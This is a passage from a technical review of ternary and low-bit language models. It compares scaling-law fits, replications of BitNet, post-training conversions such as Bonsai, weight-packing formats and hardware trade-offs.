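Benchmarks are also a coarse measure of model quality. Going from 2.4 to 3.9 billion parameters raises the 16-bit model's mean score on six tests by only 2.2 points, so a one-point gap can correspond to a considerable difference in size.

Coarseness can't be the whole explanation. The 16-bit model with 1.1 billion parameters has about the same loss as the large ternary model, yet it scores 5.8 points lower on the six-test mean and 10 points lower on LAMBADA. The two models must be good at predicting different things. Kaushal and colleagues note that the collections where the ternary model does worse may overlap with its training data, and suggest that it memorizes less of that data. A model that is worse at reproducing familiar web text will have a higher loss on web text, but may answer questions about everyday situations almost as well. If so, the benchmarks in the table understate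 how much ternary weights hurt performance on tasks that depend on recalling exact wording.

### What the fitted curves imply for larger models

Kaushal and colleagues fitted a curve to the final loss of each family, where N is the number of parameters:

- ternary loss = 185 / N^0.26 + 1.76
- 16-bit loss = 159 / N^0.26 + 1.67

Subtracting the second curve from the first gives a gap of 26 / N^0.26 + 0.09, which shrinks toward 0.09 as N grows.

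| Parameters | Ternary loss | 16-bit loss | Gap | Extra perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 billion | 2.35 | 2.18 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 70 billion | 2.04 | 1.91 | 0.13 | 14% |
| 1 trillion | 1.90 | 1.79 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Unlimited | 1.76 | 1.67 | 0.09 | 9% |

These curves approach each other but level off at losses about 5% apart, though the group reads them as converging and writes that the difference becomes insignificant at large sizes. In the paper's own figures, the ternary loss is 7% higher at 15.6 billion parameters and 6% higher at 330 billion, so making the model 21 times as large narrows the gap by one percentage point.

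A permanent gap would eventually cancel the saving in memory. On these curves, a ternary model needs about 15 billion parameters to equal the loss of a 16-bit model with 3.9 billion, but it still uses less memory because each weight takes a tenth of the bits. To equal a 16-bit model with 70 billion parameters, it needs about 760 billion, nearly eleven times as many, which removes the saving. No ternary model of any size would equal a 16-bit model with more than about 3 trillion parameters.

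These forecasts are unreliable. The constants describe models far larger than any the group trained, and at 3.9 billion parameters the terms that shrink with model size still contribute more than 0.5 to each loss. Lowering the ternary constant by 5% would remove the permanent gap. Kaushal and colleagues also tried curves with no constant, which fit slightly less well. Those curves have no floor, so the gap would eventually close.

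The curves also apply to only one training budget, 300 billion tokens. That would give a 70-billion-parameter model about four tokens per parameter, while Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect convergence. The group fitted a bell curve to the weights of each 16-bit model and found that its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the weights are, is lower for larger models. They infer that larger models need fewer bits per weight. But the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. Halving every weight would lower the entropy by one bit without making the weights any easier to round, because the ternary rule rescales them. The group's second measure, which sorts the weights into bins, shows the same general trend, but its value depends on the choice of bins.

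### Spectra's replication of BitNet

Kaushal and colleagues also trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with BitNet b1.58's own design on 100 billion tokens. It averaged 48.9 on the six tests. Microsoft had reported scores that average 48.3 for its 700-million-parameter model and about 49.7 for its 1.3-billion-parameter model. The replication's score falls between the two, as expected for its size, which supports Microsoft's published scores for its small ternary models.

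Spectra's 16-bit model with 1.1 billion parameters, however, averaged 52.2 after the same number of tokens (100 billion), 3.3 points ahead of the BitNet replication. In Microsoft's pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the 16-bit model led by only 0.8 points on a similar set of tests. Spectra's cleaner data may explain some of the difference, but Microsoft's 16-bit models may also have been weaker than they could have been.

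The group's simpler ternary design averaged 50.2, 1.3 points above the replication. About two thirds of that lead comes from BoolQ, a noisy test of yes-or-no questions. In the main Spectra runs, the ternary model with 99 million parameters scored 61.3 on BoolQ and the one with 1.5 billion scored 54.1. The simpler design is at least no worse, and leaving its activations unrounded may be part of the reason.

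Spectra also provides independent evidence for including zero as a weight value. The group trained three binary models on the same data, and the one with 1.1 billion parameters scored below the ternary model of the same size on all six tests.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Vaidhya, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Efficient Inference for Ternary Language Models*, a paper that also circulated as *Spectra 1.1*, varied the amount of text as well as the size. They trained ternary models with 99 million to 1.1 billion parameters on 20, 40, 75 and 150 billion tokens, along with corresponding 16-bit models. They then fitted a law for each kind, with N in millions of parameters and D in billions of tokens:

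- ternary loss = 2.19 + 4.73 / N^0.32 + 5.18 / D^0.81
- 16-bit loss = 2.17 + 7.86 / N^0.56 + 3.42 / D^0.53

They conclude from the exponents that ternary models benefit more from extra data than from extra parameters. In the ternary law, the data term shrinks much faster than the size term, while in the 16-bit law the two shrink at nearly the same rate.

But the data term shrinks quickly, so adding more data soon helps less. For a ternary model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens, the size term is 0.50 and the data term only 0.09. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.10, and doubling the tokens would lower it by 0.04. At 20 billion tokens, doubling the data would lower it by 0.20. For a model of this size, the two gains are equal at about 46 billion tokens, or roughly 40 per parameter. The conclusion that doubling the data helps more than doubling the parameters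 therefore holds for models trained on little text, but not for models trained as long as most current ones.

Together, the two laws imply that a ternary model with 1.1 billion parameters moves further from loss parity with a 16-bit model as training data increases. The gap is 0.13 after 20 billion tokens, 0.18 after 75 billion and 0.22 after 150 billion, all within the range that the group trained. More data lowers the loss of both models, but it lowers the 16-bit loss by more.

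This is relevant to Microsoft's experiments, in which the gap narrowed with size but the larger models also had less text per parameter. With 75 billion tokens at both sizes, the laws give a gap of 0.32 at 99 million parameters and 0.25 at 390 million. With about 200 tokens per parameter at both sizes, the gap falls only from 0.27 to 0.25. Over this range, most of the narrowing seems to come from the larger models having less text per parameter. The models are small, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be errors in the fit, but the pattern is still a reason to distrust trends from runs that use the same number of tokens at every size.

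Comparing the 2025 laws with the 2024 curves also shows that the extrapolations can settle little. The two agree closely for 3.9 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, where the 2024 curves give a gap of 0.17 and the 2025 laws give 0.16. For 70 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the 2024 curves give 0.13 and the 2025 laws give 0.02. With 15 trillion tokens, the 2025 laws put the gap at 0.12.

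Vaidhya and colleagues decided that data mattered most, so they trained three ternary models with 1.5, 2.5 and 3.6 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens. The largest scored 36.1 on MMLU, compared with 32.8 for Spectra's 3.9-billion model, which was trained on a quarter as much text. This shows that ternary models can keep improving over long runs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of more tokens, because the group also changed the data. About 80% of the new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In an earlier Spectra trial, switching a ternary model with 1.1 billion parameters from SlimPajama to FineWeb-Edu raised its average score on six tests from 50.2 to 54.9 with no extra tokens. The longer-trained model scored lower than its predecessor on LAMBADA, whose passages come from fiction, with 54.2 compared with 61.6.

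The 1.2-trillion-token models have no 16-bit counterparts. Vaidhya and colleagues compare them with the 7-billion-parameter model from Meta's first LLaMA series, which is about twice the size of their largest. The LLaMA model leads by two points on MMLU, ten on HellaSwag (76.2 to 66.3) and seven on the mathematics test GSM8K (9.7 to 3.0).

### Smaller replications

In public trials at very small sizes, ternary models did worse than full-precision ones. In *Experiments with Bitnet 1.5 (ngmi)*, joey00072 trained a BitNet model with 15.6 million parameters and a LLaMA model with 15.5 million, and the BitNet model had the worse loss curve. joey00072 asked why Microsoft's 2024 paper showed no such curve, but in a later update pointed to a public 3-billion-parameter reproduction, released under the name 1bitLLM, and called the signs promising. A poor result at 15 million parameters is compatible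 with a promising one at 3 billion, since Microsoft and Spectra found the largest gaps in their smallest models.

Veldanda (2026), in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, tested models with about 60,000 parameters, small enough for a microcontroller. An earlier project, Atome-LM, had reported that a ternary model with an unusual design beat a full-precision transformer of the same size by 22% in perplexity. Veldanda reran the comparison against five transformers that differed mainly in depth and width, using three random seeds per setting for a total of 98 runs. After 16 million bytes of training text, the worst transformer's loss was 22.6% higher than the best one's. The Atome design beat the worst transformer by about 20%, but its lead over the best was within the noise. With 130 million bytes, the Atome design won clearly, but a simpler recurrent model without its special routing did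 even better at full precision.

How much ternary weights raise the loss also depends on the transformer's shape. Veldanda tried three shapes, and after 130 million bytes of training data, ternary weights raised the loss by 5.3%, 7.0% or 8.6%, depending on the shape. The shape that did best with ternary weights did worst at full precision, and the best ternary model's loss was 7.8% higher than the best full-precision model's. Spectra used the same shape for both kinds of model at each size, so the gap it found might also change with a different shape.

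In these runs the gap between ternary and full-precision models shrank with training, from about 20% after 16 million bytes, whereas under the laws from Vaidhya and colleagues it grows with data. The shorter runs made only 245 updates, which is probably too few for many latent weights to cross a rounding threshold, and Veldanda did not tune the learning rate for ternary training from scratch. The transformers also kept 11 to 22% of their parameters at full precision, so the gap could be larger for fully ternary transformers.

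## Whether the result holds for much larger models

The matched comparisons of ternary and 16-bit models stop at 3.9 billion parameters. For larger models, the evidence comes from formulas fitted to small models, a few low-bit models with no 16-bit counterpart, and 16-bit models converted to low-bit form after training.

### What precision scaling laws predict

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that lowering a model's precision affects its loss in the same way as removing some of its parameters. They trained 465 models, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. For models with low-precision weights, they fitted this formula:

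- effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))
- loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits per weight. The other letters are fitted constants. The exponential approaches zero as P grows, so each parameter counts almost in full at high precision but only as a fraction of a parameter at low precision.

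Rounding the activations and the model's stored record of earlier tokens introduces two more multiplying factors of the same kind. If a chip does all its arithmetic at P bits, training compute is roughly proportional to N × D × P, so a developer can use a fixed compute budget for more parameters (N), more data (D) or more bits (P). Kumar and colleagues calculated that 7 to 8 bits gives the lowest loss. They warned that a model below 4 bits would need more than four times as many parameters to make up for the lost precision. In test runs with up to about 1.7 billion parameters, the optimum was close to the predicted one.

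This is weak evidence against BitNet. The optimum of 7 to 8 bits minimizes training compute, whereas BitNet trains with high-precision arithmetic and saves compute only when the trained model runs. Ternary weights also lie outside the fitted range. And Kumar and colleagues used only one architecture, while acknowledging that design changes like BitNet's can close much of the gap. A more worrying result for ternary weights is that the best training precision for a model of fixed size rises with the amount of data, since developers now train small models on a great deal of data.

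Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues at Aleph Alpha and the chip company Graphcore extended the test to lower precision in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026). They trained models with 0.8, 1.4 and 3.9 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. Their formats included ternary weights, which they count as 1.83 bits each because every block of 64 weights also needs a 16-bit scale. The effective-parameter formula still fitted well.

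Under the effective-parameter formula, with its constant for evenly spaced values (γ = 3.71), a ternary model does about as well as a 16-bit model with 39% as many parameters. It would need about 178 billion parameters to match the loss of a 16-bit model with 70 billion, and would take up 41 GB instead of 140 GB. Under the Spectra curves, it would need about 760 billion parameters. The two forecasts differ so much because the effective-parameter formula, unlike the Spectra curves, has no permanent gap in loss. The difference between a ternary and a 16-bit model of equal size shrinks toward zero as they grow, although the ternary model never quite catches up.

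Theory doesn't yet establish which forecast is right. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes two competing kinds of formula. In one, low precision reduces the model's effective size, and in the other, it adds an error to the loss. Both are purely empirical fits, and no general theory determines which is correct. If there were an added error that didn't shrink as models grew, ternary models would remain worse than full-precision ones at any size.

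### Low-bit models at equal memory

Maskey and colleagues also used their formula to work out the best use of a fixed amount of memory, and concluded that a model should have as many parameters as possible, with the fewest bits for each. The formula gives this answer whatever the value of γ, because effective parameters per bit of memory are proportional to (1 − e^(−P/γ)) / P, which falls as P rises.

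Their direct test is therefore better evidence. They used the same recipe to train three models that take up about the same memory, then tuned them to follow instructions. The first row of the table shows the result of their formula for each model, using the constant for the format they used here (γ = 3.32).

| | 4B, 16-bit | 12B, 4-bit | 31B, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters (billions) | 4.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
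| MMLU | 33.21 | 50.86 | 51.61 |
| GSM8K | 27.90 | 48.52 | 45.26 |
| HumanEval Instruct (programming) | 26.22 | 35.98 | 42.68 |
| IFEval | 51.16 | 63.45 | 62.70 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

The scores closely match the prediction. Both low-bit models easily beat the 16-bit one on all twelve benchmarks, and the 1-bit model beats the 4-bit model on nine, mostly by small margins. This strongly supports the claim that low-bit models can reach equal quality with less memory, at a much larger size than Spectra reached. However, the 1-bit model generates text more slowly than the 4-bit one and takes about 2.6 times as much computation to train on the same number of tokens. Maskey and colleagues did not train a 16-bit model with 31 billion parameters, so the test can't show whether a 1-bit model matches the loss or scores of a 16-bit model of the same size.

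Other groups put the best precision for a given model size at different points between 1 and 4 bits. *QuEST* (2025), which rounds activations as well as weights, trained stably down to 1 bit but found the best trade-off at about 4 bits. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, found that ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit weights are about equally good for their size, and generally better than binary or 4-bit weights. It also found that below 4 bits, the choice of rounding rule can change which precision wins. The effective-parameter formula obscures this by including the effect of the rounding rule in a constant.

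### The largest natively trained models

Binary models have been trained at larger sizes than ternary models. The 31-billion-parameter model from Maskey and colleagues is slightly larger than the largest binary BitNet of 2023, and its training recipe specified 150 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. It isn't strictly native, because its first 1,000 training steps used 16-bit weights.

Spectra's 3.9-billion-parameter model is still the largest ternary model with both a clear record of native training and a 16-bit counterpart. Microsoft's 2B4T is smaller, as are the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models in Falcon-E, a ternary family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

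The strongest candidate for a larger model trained from scratch is BitCPM-CANN, a family with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters that the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB trained on Huawei chips. It is unclear whether these models were trained from scratch. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, say they were, but OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-8B-unquantized* refers to "quantization-aware training", a term that also covers retraining a 16-bit model. According to OpenBMB's *BitCPM4-CANN-8B*, the three larger models keep 95.7% to 97.2% of the performance of their full-precision counterparts over 11 benchmarks. That is a good result for about a sixth of the memory, but the models do not match full precision, even though the largest has more than twice the 3 billion parameters at which Ma and colleagues expected models to start matching it.

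DeepGrove's *Maple-Preview* (2026) is larger still, with 20 billion ternary parameters in a 5.31 GB file. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. DeepGrove says it designed the model from the start to run on personal devices, but gives no training recipe. If the training was native, Maple is probably the largest native ternary model by total parameters. It adds little evidence on parity because DeepGrove provides no 16-bit counterpart for comparison.

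### Converting a finished model

Much larger ternary models have been made by converting trained models. Georganas and colleagues examined 29 models, including a ternary version of Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 made by rounding its weights after training.

Converting a trained model with little or no retraining usually lowers its quality substantially. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 64.5% to 54.7% after conversion without full retraining. Accuracy fell slightly on the reading test BoolQ (84.7% to 81.4%) but sharply on the science questions of ARC-Challenge (54.0% to 38.6%). Kumar and colleagues found that rounding after training does more damage when a model has been trained on more tokens per parameter, which makes this kind of conversion harder after long training.

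Retraining a full-precision model with low-bit weights helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on a fixed total of 100 billion tokens and varied when they switched from full precision to low-bit weights. At almost every precision, accuracy peaked when about 90% of the tokens went to full-precision training and the rest to low-bit training. Native training, which uses low-bit weights from the first step, did worse. Since it also takes no less compute per token, this suggests that native training may not be the best way to make even a ternary model.

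Liu and colleagues also found that converting a model to ternary weights changes it more than milder rounding does. Models with 3-bit or 4-bit weights recovered nearly all their accuracy after about 10 billion tokens of training, and their weights moved by only 10 to 20%. Models at 2 bits or below needed about 30 billion tokens, their weights moved by about 40%, and their accuracy leveled off before reaching the original's. The researchers infer that these lower-bit models rebuild part of what they had learned.

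The 90/10 result comes from a single small model, and it may depend on the learning rate. Veldanda tried the same split on models with 60,000 parameters. It beat ternary training from scratch when the second stage's learning rate was about ten times the first stage's peak, but did 15.3% worse at an ordinary fine-tuning rate. Even the favorable result is uncertain, because Veldanda hadn't tuned the learning rate for training from scratch.

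### Bonsai 2 and what a good conversion proves

The company PrismML has published the most impressive conversion results. Its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* introduced ternary and binary versions of Qwen3.6 27B in July 2026. In September, *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* added a ternary version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B. The new ternary version averages 1.76 bits per weight and takes up 5.9 GB, compared with about 54 GB at 16 bits. The table gives the company's own scores for the ternary models and their originals.

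| Category | Qwen3.6, 16-bit | First Bonsai, ternary | Qwen3.8, 16-bit | Bonsai 2, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 79.74 | 77.57 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 82.17 | 81.58 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 81.25 | 82.66 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 86.66 | 83.95 |
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 97.06 | 96.57 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 81.64 | 78.59 |
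| Overall | 85.0 | 80.5 | 85.4 | 83.9 |

Bonsai 2 scores 1.5 points below its original model across 20 benchmarks. The first Bonsai scored 4.5 points below its original, but on a different set of 15 benchmarks, so it's hard to tell how much the method improved. The test conditions may also have changed. PrismML named the same two instruction-following tests both times, but the 16-bit Qwen3.6 scored 78.4 on them in July and 74.53 in September.

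The remaining losses are largest in vision, knowledge and tool use. As PrismML notes, small errors can compound when a model works through many steps. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in 61% of attempts, compared with 37% for a model that is right 99% of the time. A two-point gap in tool use could therefore matter more in long unattended work than its size suggests. The first binary Bonsai, which fits on a phone, lost far more in tool use, scoring 66.0.

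These scores compare the ternary model with a 16-bit model nine times its size. PrismML says a good 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB. At that rate, a 4-bit model with about 9 billion parameters would fit in the ternary model's 5.9 GB. A ternary model that keeps 98% of the 27-billion-parameter model's quality would probably beat this smaller 4-bit model, but PrismML's score tables don't include a 4-bit model of that size.

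The Bonsai scores are strong evidence that ternary weights can hold most of what a 27-billion-parameter model has learned. But Alibaba had already trained the original model at higher precision, so PrismML only had to find ternary weights that behave like a model already known to be good. Native training has to find good ternary weights without such a model to start from, and it could fail even where good ones exist. Testing Ma and colleagues' claim would require training two 27-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data, one ternary and one 16-bit.

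### What leading developers use instead

Developers of the largest models have mostly cut precision in smaller steps. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues wrote that Meta's Llama 3 was trained at 16 bits, that developers were widely trying to move training to 8-bit floating point (FP8), and that upcoming chips would support 4-bit floating point (FP4). By early 2026, Maskey and colleagues saw a trend toward 4-bit integers with a shared scale for each block of weights, and cited Moonshot AI's large model Kimi K2 as an example.

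The hardware explains much of this choice. A GPU needs both inputs of a matrix multiplication in the same format, so software has to expand ternary weights to match the activations first, and ternary weights alone don't speed up the arithmetic. If the weights and activations are both in FP8, a chip that supports the format multiplies them faster, which saves money in both training and use.

Low-bit weights also lose their speed advantage when a provider serves many users at once, because arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, as it does when a model reads a prompt. Maskey and colleagues calculated that on Nvidia's L40S, a GPU for running models, 1-bit weights are in theory 12.8 times as fast as 16-bit ones for batches of up to 32 requests, with no advantage above 418. They measured a 7.6-fold speedup for a single request and none by a batch of 256. Their 4-bit software came much closer to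 its theoretical limit, with a 3.7-fold speedup out of a possible 3.8. Low-bit weights still save memory at any batch size.

PrismML's speeds also depend on the chip. The first ternary Bonsai model's file is about 1.5 times the size of the binary model's. On Apple's M5 Max, the binary model was 1.5 times as fast as the ternary one (87 tokens per second against 58), as expected if all the time is spent loading the weights. On Nvidia's much faster RTX 5090, it was only 1.2 times as fast (163 against 134).

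### Storing ternary weights

One byte can hold five ternary weights, because they have 243 possible combinations and a byte has 256 values. This packing takes 1.6 bits per weight, which is denser than the packings in Microsoft's software. Software usually handles weights in blocks of 128, and since 128 isn't a multiple of five, each block needs 26 bytes, or 1.625 bits per weight. The scales add a little more. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) stores each weight as an 8-bit integer for speed, because the processor's fast instructions take 8-bit inputs. That uses twice the memory of 4-bit weights.

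Georganas and colleagues at Intel found a way to get below 1.58 bits per weight. That figure applies when -1, 0 and +1 are equally common, but in the 29 models they measured, zeros made up between 30% and 51% of the weights. Their format, BITCOS, stores one bit per weight to show whether it is zero, and a second bit for the sign only if it isn't. Eight weights with four zeros take 8 + 4 = 12 bits, or 1.5 each. In general, BITCOS uses 2 − z bits per weight, where z is the share of zeros, so it beats the 1.625-bit packing when more than 37.5% of the weights are zero, as they were in 26 of the 29 models. The sparsest, a converted Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 1.485 bits, or 1.61 with its scales. The first Bonsai 27B has too few zeros to benefit.

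Besides saving space, the BITCOS format raised generation speed by up to 18% on ordinary processors and 27% on Intel GPUs, compared with good 2-bit software. On a laptop chip with eight cores and plenty of memory bandwidth, it was slower for every model because unpacking the weights took longer than loading them. Better packing would gain little, since 1.5 bits is already the theoretical minimum for storing each weight independently if half the weights are zero and the rest are evenly split between the two signs.

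Software for adapting ternary models is less mature than software for running them. Fine-tuning changes a model's latent weights, which the developer then exports as ternary weights. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, found that the export tools for Falcon-E and BitCPM first round the latent weights to a 16-bit format, which can push a weight that has only just crossed a threshold back to its old value. In one test with a very low learning rate, export cut a fine-tuned Falcon-E model's score on GSM8K from 58.79% to 0.78%. Much of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, since the exported model scored 47.07% under a looser scoring rule. Sahai and colleagues detected no loss at the learning rate that Falcon-E's developers recommend, and they also found two fixes.

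### The case for new hardware

Defenders of 1-bit models reply that today's chips are the wrong test because they are designed for multiplication, which these models' layers hardly use. Ma and colleagues made this argument in 2024, when they called for hardware built for 1-bit models. One early design, *TerEffic* (2025), runs ternary models on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and unpacks five weights from each byte with a few simple operations that add little time or circuitry. A chip that did ternary arithmetic directly could also keep some of the speed advantage that these models lose on ordinary GPUs when batches are large.

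The reply is reasonable about running costs, but it doesn't address whether large ternary models reach the same loss. It also isn't an argument for ternary weights in particular. Liu and colleagues found 2-bit weights about as good for their size and easier for hardware to handle, and want Nvidia to support 2-bit integers in its chips. Maskey and colleagues point out that new formats are expensive and take years to reach the market. Chipmakers have little reason to build for ternary weights until developers train large ternary models, which developers have less reason to do while no such chips are on sale.
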